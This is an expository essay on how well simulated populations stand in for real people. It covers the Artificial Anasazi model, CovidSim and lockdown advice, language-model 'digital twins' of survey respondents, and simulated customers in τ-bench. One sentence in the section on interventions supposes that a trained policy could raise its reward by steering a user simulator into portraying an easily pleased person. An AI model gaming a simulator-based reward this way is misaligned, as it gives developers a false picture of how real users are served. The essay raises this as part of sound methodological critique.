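The model fits history about as well when households whose farms fail move as far away as possible as when they move next door. The choice of rule would still matter greatly to anyone who wanted to act on these households. For example, a system trained to place granaries where moving families will need them would put them across the valley under the first rule and beside the failed farms under the second.

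Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that the real households probably looked for good land and for company. Such rules kept their advantage over the original in 100 runs with slightly randomized settings, which is some evidence for this conclusion. But that evidence comes from the same single curve, and they did not test whether the new rules put settlements in the right places.

Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, had already argued that indefinitely many other rules would generate the valley's history about as well, another case of equifinality. The rules would therefore need support from evidence other than the fit, and he thought there was little. The households are gone and left no documents about how they made decisions. The modelers relied on studies of later Pueblo and other farming peoples, but small farming societies differ widely in how they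 share and cooperate. The program also applies the same rules to settlers in an empty valley and to families in a catastrophe.

Later work shows that the close fit did not establish whether the simulated households were realistic. Warren, Bhat and colleagues removed environmental variation from the model and compared two assumptions about fertility that had seemed mathematically equivalent. One gave an average of 360 people and the other 189. Warren (2018), in *Simulating Prehistoric Population Dynamics and Adaptive Behavioral Responses to the Environment*, replaced the households with individuals who had realistic birth and death rates, and found that added realism could move the results away from the archaeological record. This suggests that the original fit did not come from modeling people accurately.

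### What the misfit taught

In the simulation, the population crashes in the late 1200s but some households stay on in the north of the valley, whereas the real valley emptied completely. *The Evolution of Social Behavior in the Prehistoric American Southwest* (Gumerman, Swedlund and colleagues, 2003) offers the modelers' best defense, arguing that such failures are likely to be as informative as successes because they point to causes the model lacks. Drought and falling groundwater would have forced many people out, but the land could still have fed the rest if they had scattered into small settlements, as the simulated households did. The remaining people left anyway, perhaps to find marriage partners or keep up ceremonies among those who had gone before them.

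This inference is sound if limited to the claim that the shortage of maize, as reconstructed, wasn't enough to empty the valley. Gumerman and colleagues go further in saying that social factors were undoubtedly involved. The model includes no social factors, so its results can't support them over anything else it omits. Axtell and colleagues also suggest epidemic disease combined with hunger, and Diamond mentions felled forests and exhausted soil, which are environmental causes. The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that drought and groundwater alone didn't empty the valley. Ruling out the environment as the sole cause is slightly too broad.

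The number who could have stayed is much less certain, because it depends on the calibrated harvest. Diamond puts it at 400, almost half the peak population. Perkins's *Could the Anasazi have stayed?* reports Gumerman's own estimate as between a quarter and a third of the population before the drought.

Part of the model's account of the earlier centuries also still seems sound. The harvest settings mainly raise or lower the capacity curve, while the timing of its rises and falls comes from tree rings and sediments. That timing matches the archaeological record quite well, which is decent evidence that maize supply limited the population for much of the period.

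The locations of settlements are the most promising evidence for the households' rules, because the modelers calibrated the model only to the total number of households. On the map for 1170, the largest simulated settlement is within 100 meters of the largest real one, and people later move north in both the simulated and real valleys. However, the simulated households crowd into fewer and bigger sites than the real ones did. It is also hard to say how much the rules contributed to the match, since they send families to live near water, which was concentrated along one edge of the valley. Janssen's null model has no homes in it, so testing this would require a different null model, perhaps one that places houses at random beside the water nearest to good land.

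The finding about the abandonment hardly depends on the simulated households. Jeffrey Dean, one of the modelers, had argued without a simulation in 1969 that the valley could still have supported some people. The carrying capacity leads to the same conclusion, because a simulated household can stay only if some plot still feeds it.

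## CovidSim, a simulated population used to advise on lockdowns

CovidSim simulates the spread of a virus through a whole country, person by person. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, wrote the original program to plan for pandemic influenza and adapted it to COVID-19 in early 2020. Unlike Artificial Anasazi, which represented households that had left centuries ago, CovidSim represented living people whose governments were about to decide what they could do. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, compared ways of slowing the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The British government announced advisory restrictions the same day and a mandatory lockdown a week later. Other groups were also advising the government, and the modeler Matt Keeling, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis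 of model used for Imperial Report 9*, calls it a myth that the Imperial model alone caused the lockdown.

### What the modelers measured and what they assumed

Each simulated person belongs to a household, may attend a school or workplace, and meets other people at random in the wider community. When an infected person meets someone who isn't immune, the virus may spread. Infected people may fall ill, go to hospital or die, with probabilities that depend on their age.

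The modelers based much of this population on data. They took ages and household sizes from the census, and used records of class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting distances to place people in schools and jobs. The resulting contacts matched surveys of whom people meet in ordinary life. In the simulation, about a third of transmission took place at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. For R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and people behave as usual, the modelers chose 2.4, based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

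The simulated people make no decisions. A policy enters the program as a list of changes to their contacts, and the modelers had to assume how large those changes would be:

| Policy | Assumed compliance | Assumed change in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 70% | 75% fewer outside the home |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 50% | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home |
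| People over 70 keep their distance | 75% | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere outside the home, 25% more at home |
| Everyone keeps their distance | All households | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home |
| Schools and most universities close | All schools, 75% of universities | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community |

Ferguson and colleagues described these assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic, and reported that the model reproduced effects seen in earlier epidemiological studies. But they noted that no society had tried anything so disruptive for so long. The economist Charles Manski objected to the compliance figures in particular. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), he points out that the team acknowledged that people's responses would matter, but then assumed fixed fractions without justifying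 them.

If nobody changed their behavior, which Ferguson and colleagues thought unlikely, the model predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s would halve deaths, but critical care demand would still peak at eight times capacity. Isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone and school closures together would keep deaths over two years between 5,600 and 48,000, depending on R0 and when the measures began. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that this second strategy, suppression, was the only viable one.

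### Reproducing the results

The team did not release the original code, and critics asked whether the results were reproducible. Programmers helped Imperial produce a cleaned-up public version, which is the one properly called CovidSim. In May 2020 Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge ran it for Codecheck, a project that tests whether published computations can be repeated. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, his output was identical to Ferguson's from the same code, and mostly within 5 percent of the figures in Report 9. The small differences from Report 9 came from changes to the code, slightly different population files, and averaging ten runs instead of using one.

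Relying on a single run made little difference. The physicist Ken Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh also reran the model for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) and found that total deaths varied by only around 5 percent between runs with different random numbers. They found that the settings file for one combination of policies left universities open, although Report 9 says that closing schools also closes most universities. Eglen's check could not have caught this mismatch, because a faithful rerun uses the same file.

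These checks were verification. As the University of Cambridge noted in its own account, Eglen did not review the epidemiology.

### Varying the inputs

In 2021 computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań carried out a full sensitivity analysis of CovidSim. The program has 940 input settings, many of them unused for COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the scientists explored 60 and narrowed them to the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

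They compared the spread of the outputs with the spread of the inputs using

amplification = average of (σ/μ) over the outputs ÷ average of (σ/μ) over the inputs,

where σ is a quantity's standard deviation and μ its mean. The inputs varied by about 20 percent of their means. Predicted deaths varied by 61 percent in one scenario and 39 percent in the other, so the model amplified uncertainty by factors of about three and two. In the first scenario, average deaths were almost double the prediction from the default settings, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

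Small differences in transmission compound in any growing epidemic, so amplification of this size isn't a sign of bad programming. To find which inputs mattered most, the scientists calculated each input's *Sobol index*, the share of the variance in the output that comes from varying that input alone. Three inputs together accounted for about half the variance in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and the amount by which distancing reduces contacts. Geographic details, for which the modelers had good data, mattered comparatively little.

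The analysis also cannot test the effect of anything the program leaves out, such as people staying home out of fear, because it only varies numbers already in the program.

### Fitting the deaths afterwards

Neither scenario matched Britain's recorded deaths well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Rice and colleagues got a good match by raising R0 to between 3.0 and 3.5 and starting the epidemic earlier. They concluded that CovidSim would have made a good forecast if the modelers had known these values in March. They acknowledged that changing other settings could also have matched the recorded deaths, another example of equifinality.

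A simplified calculation shows what such a fit leaves open. Suppose a share c of people comply with a policy and each of them cuts their contacts by a fraction r. If all contacts are equally risky, each case then infects

R = R0 × (1 − c × r)

others, and the epidemic shrinks if R is below 1. Deaths from infections before the policy began contain no information about c or r, because nobody had yet complied with anything. Later deaths can reveal at most the product c × r. If half the people cut their contacts by 75 percent, or 75 percent of people cut them by half, the product is 0.375 either way, and with an R0 of 2.4 both give an R of 1.5.

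Suppose the government then introduces fines that raise compliance to 90 percent. R falls to 0.78 in the first case, so the epidemic shrinks, but only to 1.32 in the second, so it keeps growing. A modeler whose simulation had matched every death up to that day would not know which outcome to expect.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument about the statistical models that governments used to manage their economies. Those models relied on relationships in past data, such as that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But that pattern arose when workers and firms expected the old policies. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, people come to expect higher inflation and ask for higher wages, and the pattern disappears. The *Lucas critique* is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another,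 because people's decisions depend partly on the policy.

CovidSim matched contact surveys that describe people in normal times. The match supports the model's baseline but doesn't show how the same people would behave in a lockdown. User simulators built from conversations with older assistants have the same limit, because matching those conversations doesn't show how users would behave with a new assistant.

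One response is to put people's reactions into the model. Bisin and Moro (2021), in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, simulated 26,600 people who go out less as infections rise. Once more than 0.1 percent of the population is infected, the share who still go out is

(0.001 / I)^0.12,

where I is the infected fraction. That comes to 76 percent when 1 percent are infected and 58 percent when 10 percent are. Over the whole epidemic, 77 percent of people caught the virus or died of it, compared with 88 percent when nobody reacted. In their simulations, a government that ignored these reactions would impose a stricter lockdown than its hospitals needed, and might then see the hospitals overrun after reopening.

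But Lucas's objection also applies to the formula, because its simulated people react to infections in the same way whatever the government announces. Using language models doesn't automatically remove the problem. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) cites Lucas as a reason to let language models supply the behavior in an epidemic simulation, and reports lower errors in forecasting infections and unemployment. It then simulates an earlier arrival of the Omicron variant by changing the infectiousness of the virus while keeping the behavioral dynamics the same. People might well have reacted differently to Omicron, and a low forecasting error doesn't show how their behavior would have changed.

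### Projections and outcomes

Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 deaths against events, because Britain did not carry on as normal. In a related test, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, applied a later statistical method to London's reported cases up to 20 March 2020. They estimated that R was already below 1 before the mandatory lockdown, and suggest that either people had changed their behavior in anticipation or Report 9's predictions were wrong.

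The first seems more likely to account for much of it. The advisory restrictions began on 16 March, so London that week did not test a scenario in which nobody reacts. Some people may have stayed home because they had heard the forecast of half a million deaths, which would have helped make the forecast false. Still, the estimate suggests that Londoners cut their contacts heavily without being legally required to, and CovidSim had no way to predict that.

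The conditions assumed in later projections did occur. In December 2021 the British government's scientific advisers projected 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England if restrictions stayed as they were. They did, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Other transmission models produced the projected range, so this comparison doesn't test Report 9 itself. Streicher and colleagues attribute the overestimate partly to the advisers' neglect of South African data showing that Omicron was milder.

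Government policy is also hard to predict. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* describes another agent-based model's projections for 72 places in autumn 2020. Actual cases fell within the projected bounds in only 27 of them. Of 17 factors examined, the only significant predictor of success was whether the modelers had guessed future policy correctly. A correct guess multiplied the odds of success by about 15, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to over 200.

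### The modelers' defense

Epidemiologists had little time. Rice and colleagues estimated that British cases were doubling around every three days in early March, so critical care units with enough capacity could run out within a week. The Imperial team had only just doubled its estimate of critical care demand, after seeing data from Italy and British hospitals. If nothing else changed, cases would have doubled about ten times during a month spent measuring compliance.

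Modelers also reply that they were comparing scenarios rather than forecasting. In *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Imperial's Marc Baguelin defines a forecast as a set of future outcomes with probabilities, and a scenario as what follows if certain assumptions hold. Streicher and colleagues answer that a scenario becomes a forecast once a government chooses it. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 8 March 2020 he had criticized a colleague's suppression scenario because it didn't explain how Britain could keep R below 1 for 18 months. He feared such modeling could become a rhetorical tool, with assumptions chosen to favor a desired outcome.

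Comparing scenarios helps when an error affects them all alike. Ferguson and colleagues reported that the relative effectiveness of policies barely changed as they varied R0 and the fatality rate. They reported no such test for compliance. Each policy has its own compliance figure, so errors in those figures may not cancel. Rankings can also depend on what the government does next. In Report 9, adding school closures to the best of the milder strategies reduced the share of deaths prevented from 49 to 29 percent. Rice and colleagues traced this to a large second wave after the measures ended. But in that scenario the government lifts everything after a few months and then does nothing, which Keeling and the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse both considered unrealistic.

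The defense is strongest for the broad warning that an unchecked epidemic would kill hundreds of thousands of people, which Rice and colleagues found unsurprising. With a fatality rate near 1 percent and about 70 million people without immunity, you can reach that conclusion by multiplication, without a simulation. The detailed population was needed for finer questions, such as which measures to combine and when to start them, and the answers to these depended much more on the untested assumptions about behavior.

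The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the figure came from Ferguson's team and that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of treating speculative modeling as fact. The estimate depends on how fully people would have obeyed an order to stay home on 16 March, when the epidemic was smaller and fewer people had reason to be afraid.

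## Language-model copies of real survey respondents

Anyone who doubted CovidSim's assumption that half of households would comply with quarantine could find the number, change it and rerun the program. A simulated person built on a language model has no such number. The developer describes someone in ordinary English, perhaps a 62-year-old nurse from Ohio who distrusts banks, and the model writes her answers. Those answers depend on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the simulated nurse turned down a loan. Running the model again with the same description can also produce a different answer.

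In return, the simulated person becomes far more versatile. The households in Artificial Anasazi could do little except farm, store maize, move and multiply, whereas the nurse can answer any question someone types, including ones the developer never thought of. Social scientists had long complained that agent-based models reduced people to a few if-then rules, and language models seemed to solve that problem.

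### How researchers checked 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language models played people or groups who interact, for example users of a social network or countries on the brink of war. They sorted the studies by how the researchers had checked their results:

| Type of check | Main check | Supporting check |
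|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgment by people or by language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with data from real people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The first column adds up to more than 35 because some studies had more than one main check. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But 15 of the 35 relied only on subjective judgments of plausibility, and 22 relied mainly on them. In at least five studies, a language model did some of the judging. They object that this is circular and that language models tend to favor their own output.

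Reproducing a well-known social pattern is weaker evidence that a simulation is realistic than it seems. In several studies, the simulated users formed echo chambers, as real users do. But language models are trained on the extensive sociological literature about echo chambers, so the model may be reproducing what that literature describes, in which case the echo chambers don't result from the agents' interactions.

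Comparisons with human data often found differences that human judges miss. Simulated conversations were longer, politer and more articulate than real ones. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. Even a simulation that matches human data well may do so on a measure that is irrelevant to its purpose. For example, realistic prose is little help to someone who wants to know how a new feed algorithm changes what people share.

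Most of the studies also reported a single run, partly because runs are expensive. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 per run with OpenAI's cheapest model in mid-2025, and that varying two settings properly takes 1,000 runs. With the larger GPT-4.1, each run cost $100, so the same exercise would come to $100,000. (They print half a million, apparently a slip.)

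They call validation the central challenge because language models make it harder to earn trust in a simulation in either of the two traditional ways. Modelers have either matched a detailed simulation closely to data about the people it represents, or kept it as simple as Schelling's, so that everyone can see why the result appears. Agents built on language models are too complex for the second approach, and few researchers have managed the first. Only one person classified the studies, and many were still preprints, so the exact counts are slightly uncertain.

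### Copies made from interviews

The review left out simulations of isolated individuals, one of which has much better evidence. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made copies of 1,052 real Americans, so they could compare each copy with the person it represented.

Park and colleagues recruited a sample that resembled the adult population in age, race, region, education and politics. Each participant spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script by sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered life stories and views on current issues, and the average transcript ran to about 6,500 words. To create each copy, they put a participant's entire transcript into a language model's instructions and told it to imitate that person.

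The participants and their copies then took the same tests:

- 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes
- a 44-item personality questionnaire
- five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger
- five published experiments, each with a treatment group and a control group

The participants took all of these again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues used this second round to calculate

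normalized accuracy = (share of answers the copy gets right) ÷ (share of answers the person repeats).

On the General Social Survey, the copies matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, and participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers. The ratio of the two is 0.85. On average, the copy matched about 122 of the 177 answers and the participant repeated about 144.

The normalized accuracy of 0.85 compares with 0.33 for random guessing, which would be right 27 percent of the time. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or roughly 102 correct answers out of 177, so those four facts were enough to reach most of the 0.85. The two-hour interview added about 20 correct answers, closing nearly half the gap between the demographic copies and people's own consistency.

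Dividing by consistency is fair, since no copy should have to predict a change of mind, but it allows scores above 1.0. Suppose the nurse says yes to a certain question with probability 0.8, independently each time she is asked. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A copy that answers with the same probabilities also matches her 68 percent of the time, and scores 1.0. A copy that always says yes is less realistic, but it matches her 80 percent of the time and scores 0.8 / 0.68 = 1.18. This may not matter to a pollster, but it is a problem for a developer who needs simulated customers to be as changeable as real ones.

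### Personality, money and experiments

Park and colleagues used correlations to score the copies on personality and economic games, again dividing by people's own consistency. For personality, the interview copies reached 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the demographic copies and 0.75 for copies made from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves. For the games, which participants played for real money, the interview copies reached 0.66, but their average error did not differ significantly from that of the simpler copies. The interviews seem to have helped more in predicting what people say about themselves than what they do with money.

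The experiments look like the greatest success. Four of the five published effects appeared among the participants, and the same four appeared among the interview copies. The sizes of the effects in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98. But the copies' effects were much too large. The table gives them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

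| Experiment | People | Interview copies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and blame | 9.45 | 12.59 |
| Fairness and emotion | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| Stepping into other people's conflicts | 0.90 | 2.98 |
| Dehumanization and harm | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 |

The first experiment's effect is so large that it accounts for most of the correlation. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.75, based on only four experiments. Demographic copies had a correlation of 0.93 across all five, so the interviews can't explain much of the correlation either. The copies may exaggerate effects partly because they differ from one another less than people do, which shrinks the spread that the effects are divided by.

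In April 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. On the General Social Survey, interview copies now scored 83 percent, copies made from survey answers 82 percent, copies made from both 86 percent, and demographic copies 74 percent. The advantage of an interview over demographics shrank from 14 points to 9, and a long questionnaire worked about as well as an interview. In the original version, copies made from survey and game answers had scored 76 percent, well below the interview copies.

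### The same people, new questions

Because the General Social Survey and many of the experiments used to test simulated people are famous, a model's training data may well include reports of how different kinds of people respond to them. A *digital twin* in this literature is a language model that imitates one particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore tested digital twins on new studies. The twins imitated members of a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and background. In an earlier test on held-out answers from the same survey, the panel's twins had a normalized accuracy of 0.88.

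Peng and colleagues invited the panel back for 19 studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. To score the accuracy of each twin's answer, the researchers divided the gap between it and the person's answer by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured how well the twins' answers to each question correlated with the people's.

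| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts alone did. They did help the twins rank people relative to one another, which is why the correlation rose. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model that knows only the demographics might answer 3 for both. If the twins given the 500 answers respond with 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the two are in the right order.

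Park and colleagues reported far higher correlations, mainly because they correlated each person's answers with the copy's across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time. If nearly everyone rates honesty high and cruelty low, a model given no information about the individuals will do the same. Its answers will correlate well with each person's, but they can't be used to predict who values honesty most. A developer who wants simulated users to differ from one another as real users do needs the correlation across people.

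The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the person it copied. The twins' answers also differed from people's in consistent directions. They showed knowledge that people lacked, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. Testing an AI product on such twins is therefore likely to overstate how well people would receive it.

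One pair of studies suggests that the twins' results depend on how well known an experiment is. The twins showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to stay with the option you get by doing nothing, in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. This is what you would expect if the model were repeating published results.

Newer models did no better. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.23, still came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Some of the shortfall arises because people are hard to predict from questionnaires. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information plus 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as such a model trained on about 180 people, even though they had seen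 no answers to that question.

### Close totals

Results from 2026 depend heavily on whether researchers looked at totals or at the people behind them. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that researchers led by the London School of Economics and New York University compared a commercial synthetic audience with online panels of 7,755 people in Britain and found closely matching survey results. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), from the polling company Verasight, reports that the company's first test of synthetic respondents came within four percentage points on common political questions. But that total hid many errors within subgroups. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), Verasight tried four popular industry methods and concluded that none could replace people. The company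 has an interest in that conclusion because it sells surveys of real people, but errors that cancel out in a total are a familiar problem from agent-based models.

As with CovidSim, simulated people can match current data and still react wrongly to a change. According to *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), Li and Ji (2026) compared simulated and real responses to eleven interventions, using data from 59,508 participants. Simulations that described people well did not necessarily predict the interventions' effects, and rewriting the instructions to make the simulated people more realistic did not reliably improve those predictions.

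### When the treatment changes the person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. A real experiment assigns people to treatments at random, so the two groups contain similar people. A simulated experiment can give both treatments to the same described person, but the model may simulate a different person each time. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves nearly everything about him open, and the model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the treatment.

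Their example is a test of two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. In the model's training data, people who have technical conversations about exercise are often serious athletes, so the simulated man who talks to the technical coach tends to become an athlete. The man who talks to the other coach tends to become someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

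Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Let athletes give either coach 6 out of 10, and let everyone else give either coach 8. The coaches are equally good, so the true difference is zero. Now suppose the model makes the man an athlete 90 percent of the time with the technical coach and 20 percent of the time with the general one. The average ratings are

technical coach: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

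general coach: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6.

The general coach appears to win by 1.4 points, but the whole difference comes from simulating a different person under each treatment. A real experiment averages responses over P(x), the share of each type of person x in the population, while the simulated one averages over P(x | a), the share of each type given treatment a. The comparison is fair only if P(x | a) is the same for both treatments.

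Lin and colleagues tested this by asking the simulated person about things that the treatment couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship. If 50 percent of simulated people are Democrats after one treatment and 70 percent after the other, the treatment has changed who is being simulated. They measured the total difference between such distributions in three settings. In one, a simulated respondent read a statement for or against stricter border enforcement before answering a question about immigration. In the other two, a chatbot praised or criticized a book or a film. For most of the six models tested, the simulated people differed substantially between treatments. For the two models that they considered weakest, the simulated people differed very little in the film setting, perhaps because those models were worse at inferring what sort of person would be having the conversation.

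Some of the drift in the survey setting might be real influence. The checks included views on terrorism and gun violence, and an argument about border security could also change a real person's stated priorities, though not their race.

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce this drift by specifying more about each simulated person in advance. They asked the simulated person additional questions after each treatment, picked one of the two sets of answers at random, and added it to the description used for both treatments. They repeated this until the two groups looked alike. Adding answers related to the topic, such as how many books someone reads in a year, usually reduced the drift. Adding general facts such as income and education, which developers usually use to describe simulated people, sometimes increased it. The estimated treatment effects changed during the first few rounds and then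 settled. Lin and colleagues had no real participants to compare with, so they can't tell whether the effects settled on the right values.

More detail in a description can also distort the simulation. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), which described the same problem earlier, warns that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the description mentions. For example, a simulated man described as reading 20 books a year may base every decision on being a reader.

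A developer who compares two versions of an assistant on simulated users is running this kind of experiment. Training makes many such comparisons, and a policy could earn a higher reward by talking in a way that leads the simulator to portray someone who is easily satisfied.

### The case for using them anyway

The best evidence for optimism comes from a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. According to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, the researchers gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants and asked it to predict the responses. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were about twice as large. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

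*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for preferences. GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by picking the more popular story, without any information about the individual. If 70 percent of people prefer one story, two random people agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while a model that always picks the popular story agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. Predicting the popular choice may be enough to estimate how much people in general value income or a long life.

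Researchers who are optimistic about simulated respondents still set fairly narrow conditions on their use. Bickley limits the *Nature* result to text-based survey experiments in the United States and recommends simulated respondents for pilot studies, where they can help researchers choose which messages to test on real people. The life-preferences researchers call their method a complement to existing ones. Even Larooij and Törnberg think simulated societies can be useful for trying out ideas early.

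Ranking messages is also much easier than measuring their effects. In the five experiments by Park and colleagues, the simulations exaggerated effects by factors ranging from 1.3 to 9, so dividing every effect by the same number would not correct them. These errors do limited harm in a pilot study, because real people respond to the chosen message before anyone relies on it. They matter more in a training run, where the simulated response is the score used to update the policy before any real person has responded.

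## The simulated customers of τ-bench compared with real people

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the company Sierra, introduced a test of AI customer service agents in which a language model plays the customer. Developers have used it widely since. The task, tools and scoring stay the same whoever plays the customer, so researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and see what changes. Two groups did this in 2026.

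### An online shop with one right answer

An *agent* is a language model that can act through software tools. In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop in 115 tasks and for an airline in 50. It gets tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a policy document that sets rules. For example, customers can exchange only delivered orders. The simulated customer gets a short instruction that the agent cannot see.

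In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. A language model writes her messages until it gives a stop signal. The program then calculates

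reward = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome, which for Mei Davis is a returned bottle and no exchange. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained the facts she asked for, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

This scoring works only if each instruction leads to a single outcome. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 agent on each draft instruction, read the conversation, and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. A language model also played the customer in those runs, so they couldn't show whether people would interpret the instructions the same way.

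Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers make mistakes. One asked for a less bright lamp, then approved the one the agent recommended without checking its features. They argue, correctly, that real customers vary in skill too, but the agent's success rate depends on how often customers make such mistakes.

A developer might use τ-bench to support a claim about an agent's success rate, such as that it would resolve 70 percent of customers' requests, a claim that one agent is better than another, or a claim about how an agent fails, such as that it mostly mixes up products. Simulated customers can be good enough to support one of these claims but not the others.

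### The success rate with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which made 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. In both cases, the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with one of them. With that simulator, the agent failed about two-fifths less often than with people.

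The simulated customers also wrote differently. These are the shares of customers' messages with certain features, for people and for the model GPT-4o:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Signs of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after an error, and took eight turns in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, mentioned without being asked again that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

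Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents by giving complete information and staying cooperative when agents make mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't change one behavior at a time to see which ones raise the agents' success rate.

The human figure isn't a perfect standard either. The participants were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which the participant had ignored the instructions or answered the survey carelessly. When they tested this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that an author had accepted. Discarding people who stray from their instructions probably raises the human success rate, so the gap might have been wider without the filter.

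### Equal averages can hide errors

Two success rates can agree on average while disagreeing about which tasks are hard. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this by sorting tasks into levels of difficulty and comparing people with simulated customers at each level. Their *calibration error* is

Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i is the agent's success rate with people at level i, s_i is its success rate with simulated customers, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level.

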